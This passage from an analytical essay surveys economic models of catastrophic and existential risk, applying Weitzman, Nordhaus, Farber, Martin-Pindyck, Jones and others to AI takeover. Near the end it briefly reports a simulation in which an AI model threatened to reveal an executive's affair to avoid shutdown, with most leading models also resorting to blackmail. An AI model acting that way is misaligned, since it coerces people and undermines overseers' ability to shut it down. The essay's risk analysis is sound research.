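The formula applies to any life-ending catastrophe. Besides climate change, Weitzman listed biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, strangelets, pandemics, "runaway computer systems" and nuclear proliferation. He thought none of them was as critical as climate change, though he admitted that this might be "little more than raw intuition". To support this view, he compared threats by the two kinds of knowledge in his theorem, k and n, but he did so for only two of them.

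Genetically modified crops have a high k. Evolution has tried countless combinations of genes over millions of years and kept the fittest, so an artificial gene that suits farmers is unlikely to spread through the wild and overwhelm wild plants. Asteroids have a high n, because astronomers can track their orbits and count past collisions. Weitzman considered both numbers low for climate change, because humanity was adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere at a speed that might have no precedent in billions of years, and past data could not put a reliable upper limit on the warming.

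Weitzman did not apply the test to runaway computers, but doing so is fairly easy. For n, nobody has observed what happens when AI systems far more capable than people operate across the world. Failures of weaker systems provide some evidence, but its value depends on whether stronger systems would fail in the same way, which is much of what people disagree about. For k, AI has no equivalent of natural selection's long trial of genes, and no physical law limits the harm. People may be able to switch off a dangerous system, but that is an assumption about the system and its users. On both counts AI seems to belong with climate change, though the evidence about AI is probably weaker, because climate scientists have ice cores and a good understanding of how carbon dioxide traps heat.

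But a low n + k is not enough to put AI first, because it describes how slowly probabilities fall in the tail, not how large they are to begin with. For climate change, Weitzman averaged the results of 22 studies, allowed for carbon that warming would release from soils and the seabed, and estimated a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. The second figure is thousands of times the chance of a very large asteroid impact over the same period. He called his warming estimates "unbelievably crude", but they were based on published research, and he had nothing similar for AI.

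The theorem also fits AI less well for another reason. Warming can be mild or severe, so economists can ask how fast the probabilities fall as temperatures rise. If a machine takeover either happens or does not, there is no long tail to estimate, and the result depends only on the single probability q in the worked example. Fat tails matter more for gradual kinds of AI harm, such as failures spreading through infrastructure, where the damage could be almost any size.

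### Nordhaus's objections

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of the economics of climate change, published a critique within months. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the argument in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), where he distinguished three degrees to which extreme outcomes can affect a decision.

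His example was a building code for an earthquake zone. Suppose planners consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and decide to ban buildings within 100 metres of the fault. They then repeat the analysis with rarer and rarer earthquakes.

- Under **tail irrelevance**, the rarer earthquakes make little or no difference to the distance.
- Under **weak tail dominance**, the distance grows considerably but eventually settles.
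- Under **strong tail dominance**, it grows to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settles, so there is no best policy.

The dismal theorem describes strong tail dominance. Nordhaus used a simplified model to show that a fat tail alone is not enough to cause it. Suppose the probability density of consumption C near zero is proportional to C^m, so a larger m means a thinner tail. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where a larger η means stronger aversion to risk. Its expected value then depends on the integral of C^(m − η) down to zero, which is finite if η is less than m + 1 and infinite otherwise. The theorem therefore requires a very fat tail, very strong aversion to risk, or some of both.

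Nordhaus looked at economic collapses in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to find out how fat the tail is. In 11% of the ten-year periods he examined, output per person fell by at least 15%, and in about 1% it fell by more than half. Liberia had the worst collapse, a fall of 89% between 1984 and 1994. War and the oil market caused most of the largest collapses. None of the 25 deadliest natural disasters caused a major economic collapse.

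Nordhaus measured the tail by its Pareto parameter, which is larger when the tail is thinner. He estimated it at 4.22 for all the collapses and 2.36 for those of more than 70%. Taking 3 as an illustration, he concluded that the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe. But the threshold in his example should be 3, because he measured the slope of the cumulative distribution, which is already one more than the exponent m of the density. The threshold for η is therefore the Pareto parameter itself. Weitzman's value of 2 for η is still below both estimates, but the lower estimate has a margin of error of 0.75, so the true threshold could be below 2.

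These data also have limited relevance to AI. When Liberia collapsed, the rest of the world economy kept working, and trade and aid were still available. The sample includes only countries that survived to publish statistics, so it cannot include a disaster that kills everyone. Nordhaus also argued from 400,000 years of ice-core records that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming, but no comparable record exists for AI.

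Nordhaus's objection to unlimited payments does apply to AI. If deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, a model where zero consumption is infinitely bad would imply that people should pay it even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thought this absurd and argued that near-zero consumption must be extremely but not infinitely bad. He also pointed out that the dismal theorem does not include policies. If nothing can prevent the worst outcomes, they should not affect what anyone does, however much they contribute to the expected loss. Likewise, a large expected loss from AI would not show that any particular safety measure was worth its cost.

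### Too many catastrophes

Nordhaus argued in his first critique that the theorem would apply to too many things. His examples, which the science writer Ronald Bailey quoted in Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, included "runaway computer systems" and "enslavement by advanced robots" as well as rogue weeds and alien invaders. Nordhaus wrote that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety". He added that these threats might be even more uncertain than global warming, because biology and technology have fewer well-understood constants than geophysics. He meant this as a reason to doubt the theorem, but if the theorem is sound, it is also a reason to worry about AI at least as much as about the climate.

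Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, called this guilt by association. He argued that if half a dozen other threats might have fat tails, economists should make a rough estimate for each, and that their existence was no reason to ignore climate change. He again listed runaway computer systems among the threats, and again made no estimate for them.

Weitzman agreed that nobody would really pay an infinite amount. Economists could remove the infinity by putting a floor under consumption or cutting off the tail, but the result would be a large finite number that depended on exactly where they set the floor or cutoff. Nordhaus's later data on national collapses do not fully resolve this problem. They suggest that the average is finite, but a finite average can still be very sensitive to what economists assume about extremes.

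Weitzman also argued that when equally credible experts disagree, people should lean towards caution rather than split the difference. If one expert advises a homeowner to buy fire insurance and another advises against it, the homeowner should favour buying, because an uninsured fire is much worse than an unneeded policy. The payment formula gives the same result for AI. Suppose someone gives equal weight to two experts, one of whom puts the chance of a life-ending AI catastrophe at 1% and the other at one in a million. The average chance is almost exactly 0.5%. With λ at 1,000, this person should pay 83%, not far below the 91% they should pay if the more worried expert were certainly right. Making the sceptic's estimate another thousand times lower would barely change the answer.

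This reasoning is powerful, but it works for any threat that a single credible person takes seriously, so the result depends heavily on who counts as credible. Nordhaus's alien invaders would also rank highly if one expert in two gave them a 1% chance.

The two economists also disagreed about how much people could learn in time. Nordhaus thought people would notice rapid warming and respond, but would have no time to respond to a strangelet. According to Bailey, even the most extreme settings in Nordhaus's climate model left 80 years to eliminate emissions. Weitzman replied that the climate system's slow response was worrying, because about 35% of any extra carbon dioxide is still in the air after a century, and 20% after a thousand years. AI could resemble either case. If harm builds up over decades, people may have many chances to correct it, unless they have become too dependent on the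 systems that cause it. A system that quickly improved itself and resisted interference would be more like a strangelet.

By 2010 Nordhaus had softened his tone somewhat. He still found no evidence of strong tail dominance for climate change, but he listed "robotic enslavement" with asteroids, earthquakes and financial crises among the possibilities that justified careful attention to extreme events.

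### Robots in *Climate Shock*

Weitzman returned to the comparison in *Climate Shock*, written with Gernot Wagner, and this time gave a reason for setting AI aside. The book compares eight worst cases: asteroids, biotechnology, climate change, nanotechnology, nuclear weapons, pandemics, robots and strangelets. Wagner and Weitzman wrote that society would ideally carry out a cost–benefit analysis of each. (The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck have since shown why it is a mistake to do this for one threat at a time.) In the meantime, Wagner and Weitzman compared the threats by probability, impact, historical precedent, scope for a response, and the gap between what people were doing and what was needed.

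Wagner and Weitzman eliminated asteroids because the problem had a known and affordable solution. Launching a test of a way to deflect one would take ten years of research and $2–3 billion. They eliminated strangelets and robots because these seemed too improbable. They ranked climate change above the remaining four threats. They put the chance of eventual warming above 6°C at about 10%, and thought governments were doing far less about climate change than about terrorism or pandemics. They also cited geological evidence that the last time the air held as much carbon dioxide as today, over 3 million years ago, the sea was up to 20 metres higher.

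Some of these comparisons were uneven. To show that much was already being done about nuclear weapons, Wagner and Weitzman cited the hundreds of billions of dollars that the United States spends on its military, intelligence and security services. Much of that money has little to do with preventing nuclear war, and some of it pays for nuclear weapons. They discussed biotechnology mainly in terms of modified crops and said little about engineered pathogens. They admitted that they were not experts on any of the threats except climate change.

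The economists' argument against the robot scenario was that a takeover "certainly hasn't happened before". They accepted that it could happen, but said that if they had to give a probability, it would be "very, very small".

Whether the past can support such a conclusion depends on how many chances the event has had to occur. It can in the case of strangelets. Parson explained that physicists used the Moon's survival under cosmic rays throughout its history to help calculate upper limits on the danger from particle accelerators.

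There is no such record for AI. Before 2015 nobody had built a machine that could have taken over the world, so there would have been no takeover whether advanced AI was going to be dangerous or harmless. The absence of one is therefore not evidence for either view. In the same way, nobody in 1940 could have inferred from history that nuclear war was very unlikely. The lack of precedent is a good reason to think that a takeover was impossible with past technology, but we can infer very little from it about future technology.

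Wagner and Weitzman's 2015 argument about AI also seems inconsistent with Weitzman's earlier work. In 2009, Weitzman treated the lack of precedent for such rapid emissions as a reason to worry more about the climate, because it left few observations from which to estimate the risk. In 2015, he and Wagner treated the lack of precedent for a robot takeover as a reason to worry less. The two arguments are compatible if a lack of precedent adds to worry only when a danger has a known mechanism, and climate change has one while AI does not. That view is reasonable, and it would also exclude alien invasion. But it requires an argument that no plausible mechanism exists for AI, which Wagner and Weitzman did not offer.

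It is also unclear how small a probability has to be before people can ignore it. Wagner and Weitzman reported upper limits for strangelets of between 0.0000002% and 0.002%, and commented that the chance might as well be zero. But with λ at 1,000, Weitzman's own formula gives a payment of about 2% of consumption at the higher limit. An upper limit is not a best estimate, and the true chance may well be zero. The payment falls below 0.1% of consumption only if the chance is less than about one in a million. Someone who calls an AI takeover very, very unlikely might mean a chance of 1 in 10,000, for which the formula gives a payment of 9%.

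### Farber's sliding rule

The legal scholar Daniel Farber proposed a rule for cases in which nobody can supply a probability at all. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, asked decision-makers to pick the worst and the best outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, and then to choose a number α between 0 and 1 that expresses how pessimistic they want to be. The expected cost of doing nothing is

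α × (harm in the worst case) + (1 − α) × (harm in the best case)

where a benefit counts as negative harm. If α is 1, only the worst case matters, as in the strictest versions of the precautionary principle. As α falls, the rule gives more weight to what people would lose by being too cautious. It is not a probability, although a hunch about probabilities may influence it.

Farber applied the rule to climate change with deliberately optimistic assumptions. He took the worst case to be the collapse of the world economy, at a cost of $1,000 trillion, and the best case to be a gain of $1 trillion from warming. Even with α at 0.01, the cost of inaction is 0.01 × 1,000 − 0.99 × 1, or about $9 trillion. (He based the worst case on a figure of $10^16, which is actually $10,000 trillion and raises the cost of inaction to about $99 trillion.) Because the best case is so modest, almost any α supports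 a large effort to prevent warming.

Farber was more lenient towards nanotechnology. It might produce cancer treatments, cheap renewable energy and clean water, so a ban could sacrifice large benefits. He recommended safety research and limits on public exposure in the meantime, but no general halt to development. His main concern was that tiny particles might damage lungs or other organs. He was not writing about the self-copying machines at the top of Bostrom's list, which could do far more harm in the worst case.

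Farber did not discuss AI, but AI resembles nanotechnology in that its best case is very large. Suppose AI's worst case is the same $1,000 trillion collapse and its best case is a $100 trillion gain. With α at 0.01, the expected cost of letting development continue is $10 trillion minus $99 trillion, or −$89 trillion, so development should continue under the rule. Stopping is the better choice only if α is above about 0.09. The degree of pessimism that justifies spending trillions of dollars on the climate would therefore also allow AI development to continue, even though the two worst cases are equally bad.

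The result changes if the worst case for AI is extinction and future generations count. If the loss is $100,000 trillion, the rule favours stopping whenever α exceeds about 0.001. Someone who agrees with Wagner and Weitzman that a takeover is too improbable to consider would leave it out of the worst case. Farber's rule doesn't require an exact probability, but people still have to decide which outcomes are plausible enough to include.

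## Cost–benefit models of which threats to avert and how much AI risk to accept

Posner, Weitzman and Farber all weighed the harm from a catastrophe against the cost of preventing it, one catastrophe at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that this method can fail when there are several large threats, even if every estimate of cost and benefit is correct. The seven threats they considered do not include AI. Later economists have modelled AI separately, as a technology that brings both growth and danger. Depending on their assumptions, they conclude that people should stop AI development, slow it down, speed it up or spend heavily on safety.

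### Why threats cannot be judged one at a time

Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of averting a threat by willingness to pay, defined as the largest share of consumption that people would give up, now and forever, to remove it. In their simplest example, risk aversion (η) is 2, and two disasters are certain to happen later, each of which would halve consumption.

If only one disaster threatened, people would pay 33% of their consumption to avert it. If two threatened, they would pay 40% to avert either one, because the other would leave them poorer, and a further loss hurts people more when they are poorer. They would pay 60% to avert both, which is less than the 80% obtained by adding the two separate amounts.

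Now suppose that averting each disaster costs 35%. Both pass the ordinary test, since 40% is more than 35%, but people should avert only one. Once they have, only the other disaster is left, and averting it is worth 33%, which is less than it costs.

The general rule uses two numbers for each threat i: willingness to pay, w, and the cost of averting the threat, τ, as a permanent share of consumption. Martin and Pindyck convert both into utility:

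B_i = (1 − w_i)^(1−η) − 1

K_i = (1 − τ_i)^(1−η) − 1

People should then choose the set of threats that makes this ratio as large as possible:

(1 + the sum of the B_i) / (the product of the (1 + K_i))

Benefits add but costs multiply, so another threat belongs in the set only if its ratio of B to K is greater than 1 plus the total B of the threats already there. This threshold rises as people protect themselves against more threats. The ordinary test works if η is 1 or if the total benefits are small.

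The rule also shows that working down a list of threats from the worst can be a mistake, even if the list ranks them correctly by seriousness. In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, averting the worst of three threats is worth half of consumption and costs a third. Averting each of the other two is worth three-eighths and costs a fifth. Someone who could avert only one should choose the worst, which gives a ratio of 1.33. Averting all three gives 1.37, but averting only the two lesser threats gives 1.41.

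Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to rough estimates for seven threats, converting deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption.

| Threat | Events per year | Average loss | Cost of averting | Willingness to pay, η = 2 | Willingness to pay, η = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mega-virus | 0.02 | 17% | 2% | 15.9% | 30.9% |
| Climate catastrophe | 0.004 | 20% | 4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 0.04 | 6% | 3% | 8.6% | 14.1% |
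| Bioterrorism | 0.04 | 3% | 3% | 4.7% | 7.9% |
| Floods | 0.17 | 1% | 2% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
| Storms | 0.14 | 1% | 2% | 5.1% | 8.2% |
| Earthquakes | 0.03 | 1% | 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% |

Averting any one of the threats passes a cost–benefit test on its own at both levels of risk aversion (η). But when all the threats are considered together and η is 2, people should avert only five of them and accept climate catastrophe and earthquakes. When η is 4, they should avert the virus, climate catastrophe, nuclear terrorism and floods, and accept the other three. The higher η moves climate catastrophe from fifth to second in the ranking by willingness to pay, because it is rare but severe and more risk-averse people give severe losses more weight.

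These results are more useful for illustrating the rule than for deciding policy, because they rest on uncertain inputs. Martin and Pindyck averaged two published figures, one fourteen times the other, to get their rate for nuclear terrorism, and the cost of averting a mega-virus was their own best guess.

### AI as an eighth threat

Martin and Pindyck named a few other dangers that they had ignored, including nuclear war, asteroids and nanotechnology, but not AI. Adding AI would require estimating how often the catastrophe happens, how much it destroys and what it costs to avert, as with the other threats.

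The model keeps the frequency of a catastrophe constant over time, which suits AI poorly because the danger presumably depends on how capable the systems are. The size of the loss is a more serious problem. With the distribution of losses that Martin and Pindyck use, expected utility is finite only if the average loss is below 50% when η is 2, or below 25% when η is 4. This is the difficulty behind the dismal theorem. They also treat the death of a given share of the population as equivalent to losing at least five times that share of consumption, so the death of a fifth of the population already amounts to losing all consumption, and the model cannot represent extinction.

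A milder AI catastrophe does fit the model. Suppose it were as frequent as the climate catastrophe in the table but destroyed 40% of consumption on average. If people paid to remove this danger, the best choice among the original seven threats would stay the same, because the payment would reduce consumption by the same proportion whatever else they decided. If they could not remove it, they would expect to be poorer, and protection against other threats would be worth more. With η at 2, Martin and Pindyck's rule would then add climate catastrophe to the threats worth averting.

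The cost of averting an AI catastrophe is the hardest of the three inputs to define. For other threats, it is the cost of measures such as vaccines and inspections. The surest way to avert an AI catastrophe is not to build advanced AI, which has a cost that includes all the growth it would have brought. Martin and Pindyck extend their model to "bonanzas", events that make people richer, but treat these as separate from catastrophes. With AI the two are probably linked, since a system powerful enough to transform the economy is also more likely to be dangerous.

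### How much extinction risk is growth worth?

The Stanford economist Charles Jones put growth and extinction into the same model. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a paper whose final version appeared in 2024, supposed that advanced AI raises consumption by g = 10% a year for as long as people use it. Each year of use also brings a chance δ of extinction, so the probability of surviving T years is

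S(T) = e^(−δT)

The utility of consuming c is

u(c) = ū + c^(1−η)/(1−η), or ū + log c if η is 1

Death has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. Jones chose ū so that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, which is roughly the American ratio (about $250,000 to $40,000). If η is more than 1, no amount of consumption can raise utility above ū, but if η is 1, utility has no upper limit.

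As people get richer, they value a year of life at more years of consumption. Jones showed that they should stop using the AI when this multiple reaches g/δ. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, so they should keep using it until the multiple rises from six to ten.

| η | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

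If δ is 2%, g/δ is only 5. The multiple is already higher than that, so people should never start using AI, whatever the value of η. Jones described his values of 1% and 2% for δ as "completely made up". Moving from one to the other can change the best policy from forty years of AI to none, and nobody knows how to measure that difference in risk.

Rich and poor people would also reach different answers. With η at 2, someone with average American consumption should accept a risk of up to 1.7% a year in return for 10% growth. The limit is 4% for someone with half the average consumption and 0.8% for someone with twice the average. But extinction would kill all three, so they cannot each choose their own limit.

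### A worked calculation

In a second model, Jones assumes that the whole risk comes at once, when people first adopt the AI. He asks how large this one-off risk could be before adoption became a mistake. If η is 2 and present consumption is 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Jones discounts future utility at 2% a year, of which one percentage point reflects the yearly chance of dying from ordinary causes.

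1. **Without AI**, consumption grows by 2% a year. A constant utility of 7 would be worth 7/0.02 = 350. The shortfall, 1/c, shrinks by 2% a year and is worth 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25. The future is therefore worth 350 − 25 = 325.
2. **With a "singularity"**, which in this model means that consumption becomes infinite immediately, the shortfall disappears and the future is worth 350.
3. **The gamble is worth taking** if (1 − δ) × 350 is more than 325, which means that δ has to be below 7.1%.
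4. **If AI also halves mortality**, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years and the discount rate falls to 1.5%. The future with AI is then worth 7/0.015 = 467, and the highest acceptable risk rises to 30%.

Infinite wealth alone justifies only about a 7% risk of extinction, but much longer lives justify about four times that risk, because additional years of life keep their value while people soon get little from additional consumption.

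| η | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Giving more weight to the future can make people more or less cautious. When Jones reduced the discount rate to 0.55%, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption (with η at 2) fell from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. When people also lived longer, the same reduction raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. Part of the reason is that he kept the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. But even with a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50% to someone who simply adds up everyone's well-being.

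Jones's result for longer lives depends on comparing a world in which AI halves mortality with one in which mortality never improves. If slower or more specialised AI could produce the same medicines a few decades later, the gain from taking the risk would be much smaller. He also treated a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledged that many people would disagree, and that their view could lead to lower limits on acceptable risk.

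### Paying to reduce the risk

A risk that is worth taking may also be worth reducing. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that people will develop advanced AI anyway and asked how much they should spend to make it safer. He began by noting that the United States gave up about 4% of its GDP in response to Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

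Jones's model also accounts for how effectively spending reduces risk. In the baseline, the risk of extinction is 1% over ten years, and safety work can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones concluded that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, although it was zero in a third of the runs. These figures give no weight to future generations.

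The baseline figures in this March 2025 version appear inconsistent. Jones estimates that eliminating all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP, over two and a half times as much. This is probably because he measured spending against ten years of income but the value of life against one. If he had measured both the same way, each result would apply to a risk ten times as high. The best amount to spend would be 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk, 8.3% for a 5% risk, and zero for a 1% risk.

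The case for large spending remains, but it depends more on the size of the risk. Jones chose 1% as a cautious figure and noted that the median AI researcher in a large survey gave 5% or 10%, depending on the question. With those figures, and if the danger falls within ten years, the corrected model still supports spending 8% to 16% of GDP a year.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley make a related argument in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* As Jones summarises it, standard cost–benefit analysis can justify spending large sums to reduce existential risk even if future generations are given no weight. If a life is valued at $10 million, reducing the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 to each person alive today, or $3.4 trillion for about 340 million Americans.

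The argument depends on how much safety the money buys. On Jones's baseline assumptions, reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would cost about a third of a year's GDP, or $27,000 per person, so it would fail the test. It would pass if safety work were three times as effective. Jones's formula may underestimate the effect of early spending. In his baseline, the first $100 billion would reduce the risk by only about 0.001 percentage points, but the first projects in a field that has had little money could achieve far more.

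Spending to reduce AI risk could also do harm. In a discussion of Jones's paper under the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or powers of ten), a commenter noted that people who try to reduce AI risk often accuse one another of increasing it. The commenter would therefore be very concerned if a government began spending $100 billion a year on the problem. Jones's simulations allow for the possibility that spending achieves nothing, but not that it increases the risk.

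On Shulman and Thornley's approach, ordinary cost–benefit analysis may be enough to justify spending on AI safety. But because it gives no weight to future generations, a ranking based on it would give extinction no special priority over other causes of death.

### Slower adoption

Jones's models offer a choice between using AI and not using it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, added the option of waiting. In their model, businesses in many sectors can adopt a new technology that might be open to harmful misuse, and society learns about the danger over time. They found that the best policy is to adopt gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later, and that faster growth in the technology's productivity can be a reason to adopt it more slowly if the possible damage is large and grows with productivity.

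A simplified two-period example shows why. Suppose a technology yields a benefit of 1 in the first period and G in the second, and has a 10% chance of causing irreversible damage of 6 × G. People who wait one period learn whether it is dangerous and adopt it only if it is safe.

| | Adopt now | Wait one period |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, G = 1 | 1 + 1 − 0.6 = 1.4 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast progress, G = 3 | 1 + 3 − 1.8 = 2.2 | 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 |

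People should adopt the technology immediately if progress is slow but wait if it is fast, because faster progress increases the damage they could avoid by waiting without increasing the benefit they give up in the first period.

With fast progress, a company that bears only a third of the damage would adopt immediately instead of waiting, because its expected gain from doing so is 1 + 3 − 0.6 = 3.4. Acemoglu and Lensman concluded that regulation can help for this reason, but that applying the same rule to every sector is generally not enough.

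The argument for waiting assumes that people can learn about the danger without using the technology widely. If the harm becomes visible only in widespread use, waiting also postpones the knowledge that would justify adopting the technology. The argument is also weaker if adoption is easy to reverse, because people can then adopt early and stop if something goes wrong.

Slowing AI development may also gain less time than people expect. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for comparing the dates at which AI reaches a given capability when developers devote different shares of growing resources to research. Because the resources grow exponentially, halving the share delays a distant milestone by no more than the time the resources take to double. If they double every year, the delay is about a year, whether the milestone was five years away or fifteen.

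### Whether to build it at all

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, compare several possible futures with transformative AI, which they define as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people. In the best future, "cornucopia", the AI's goals match human welfare and the economy grows much faster than it ever has. In others, a misaligned AI takes control and humans become extinct, either immediately or later. They expect AI to take over important decisions even if nobody wants it to, because companies that keep slower human decision-makers will lose to those that don't.

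They concluded that people should be willing to pay a lot to reduce the risk, even if it is small. If people cannot eliminate it, it may be better not to develop transformative AI. As in Jones's model, this conclusion depends on a ceiling on utility. Without one, the gains from cornucopia can outweigh the risk of extinction, although people should still pay large amounts for safety.

Growiec and Prettner's answer seems stricter than Jones's, and their scenarios of delayed extinction suggest one possible reason. Jones's 7.1% limit applies to a one-time risk. In the worked calculation, a permanent risk of just 0.15% a year would cancel the whole benefit of infinite consumption, because it reduces the value of every later year.

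### Growth that pays for safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025; revised January 2026) rejects the assumption, made in everything so far, that people who decline to develop AI are safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, a world that stops developing new ones still faces the risk from the existing ones. Faster progress can then reduce the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people richer and so more willing to pay for safety. The paper concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises risk is usually above zero and could well be high.

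In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner gave as a further reason that faster progress means less time at each level of technology. Suppose humanity's present technologies carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction until better defences arrive. If those defences take a hundred years, the total risk is about 10%, and if they take fifty, it is about 5%. They called the resulting pattern, in which risk rises and then falls as society gets richer, an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern economists have proposed for pollution.

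Jones's calculation depends heavily on this assumption. If the world without AI faced a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and AI removed that risk, the acceptable risk from AI in exchange for infinite consumption would rise from 7.1% to 11.7%.

The argument is strongest for dangers that last as long as a technology does, such as those from a nuclear arsenal. It is weaker for a danger that comes from taking a particular step, such as switching on the first system that can escape human control. Taking that step sooner does not make it safer and leaves less time to prepare. The 2024 argument also applies to "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all technologies speed up together, whereas a race to build more capable AI accelerates the danger more than the defences. Finally, a richer society becomes safer only if its government acts on people's greater willingness to pay for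 protection.

| Model | Main result | Assumption it depends on most |
|---|---|---|
| Jones on growth | Accept a one-off risk of about 5% for 10% growth if η is 2, and 35% if η is close to 1 | Whether utility has a ceiling, and whether AI lengthens lives |
| Jones on spending | Spend an average of 8.1% of GDP a year on safety, before the correction above | The size of the risk, and how much of it money can remove |
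| Acemoglu and Lensman | Adopt slowly at first | People learn about the danger while they wait |
| Growiec and Prettner | Possibly do not build transformative AI if some risk remains | Utility has a ceiling |
| Trammell and Aschenbrenner | Some growth reduces total risk | The world is already in danger, and wealth leads to more protection |

These results contradict each other less than they appear to, because someone could consistently want faster progress in vaccines, slower adoption of AI in power stations and more spending on AI safety. They conflict most clearly over what happens if people hold back. Jones compares AI with a world that continues safely without it, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat that world as having dangers of its own.

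### Why societies spend too little on prevention

In *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture published by the Australian Treasury, the economist and Australian government minister Andrew Leigh gave five reasons why governments do not already spend heavily on averting global threats, even if such spending is justified. Future people have the most to lose but cannot vote or bargain. Each country benefits from the others' precautions, so it has a reason to let them pay. Companies and states gain profits or power from dangerous capabilities, but much of the benefit of safety goes to their rivals. Officials may underestimate a risk that has no track record. Politicians get little credit for preventing a disaster. Leigh pointed out that SARS, Ebola and several other outbreaks had given governments ample warning of a pandemic, yet many rich countries still lacked protective equipment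 and testing capacity when Covid-19 arrived.

Some of these reasons are less convincing for a country as large as the United States. If a small reduction in risk is worth trillions of dollars to Americans alone, foreigners' failure to pay and future generations' lack of a say don't explain why the US government spends so little. Uncertainty about the risk and the poor political rewards of prevention explain it better.

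Competition can also lead developers to take risks when everyone understands the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to build advanced AI in which a catastrophe would harm every competitor. A developer that expects its rival to go ahead regardless faces much the same risk whether or not it also goes ahead, so its choice depends only on the prize for winning. The prospect of catastrophe therefore deters no one from racing, however severe the harm would be. The paper also cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner that a higher risk of extinction makes people more impatient, which reduces their investment in safety.

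Leigh chose AI and engineered pandemics as his two leading cases. He relied mainly on Ord's estimates, in which AI accounts for about 10 percentage points and engineered pandemics for about 3, together roughly three-quarters of a total risk of about 17%. His ranking is therefore not independent evidence that these two threats are the most likely.

He did give separate reasons to take each threat seriously. Natural diseases that kill very quickly tend to spread less, but someone could engineer a disease that is both very deadly and fast-spreading. Researchers had already made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000. For AI, he cited a simulation in which Anthropic's model threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being shut down, and most other leading models also used blackmail.

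Leigh's view of bioterrorism differs sharply from that of Martin and Pindyck, who assumed that an attack would probably not kill large numbers of people and would reduce consumption by about 3%. The historical record supports their assumption. A study Leigh cited found 33 biological attacks between 1970 and 2019, which killed nine people in total. But Leigh argued that the attackers had lacked the ability to do worse, and that AI and cheaper DNA synthesis may now be removing that limit. If he is right, past attacks are a poor guide to future ones, and bioterrorism could move from near the bottom of Martin and Pindyck's table to the top.

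### Where the probabilities come from

None of these models can show how likely an AI catastrophe is, because each uses an assumed probability or an assumed formula that produces one. They can therefore rank ways to spend money, but cannot rank threats by likelihood.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the more basic criticism that models like Jones's assume a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. That assumption is one of the main points in dispute. Anyone who doubts it can enter a lower probability, but the equations don't show how much lower it should be.

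The assumed probability of catastrophe can determine whether to spend anything on preventing it. In the corrected version of Jones's spending model, with his other baseline assumptions, the best amount to spend is zero for any ten-year risk below about 2.4% and almost a sixth of GDP for a ten-year risk of 10%. Wagner and Weitzman, who called the chance of a robot takeover "very, very small", would therefore spend nothing under this model.

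The models are more useful for finding out which disagreements matter. With η at 2, Jones's limit changes little whether AI brings 10% growth or infinite wealth, so economists who disagree about growth could accept the same policy. It matters far more whether AI would lengthen lives, whether the danger comes once or every year, and how much safety a given sum can buy. Researchers can study this last question without first agreeing on the probability of extinction, for example by testing how much a safety method reduces dangerous behaviour in existing systems.

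## Roubini's megathreats and other economists' threat lists

Other economists have ranked threats without a model or a poll, by reading evidence from many fields and saying which dangers worry them most. This lets them include threats whose frequency nobody can estimate, and connections that the models leave out, but readers have to trust their weighting. Nouriel Roubini of New York University, who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, is the most instructive case. Between 2022 and 2026 he went from listing AI among ten threats to treating it as the main reason for optimism about the American economy, while changing surprisingly little of his argument.

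### Ten trends that feed one another

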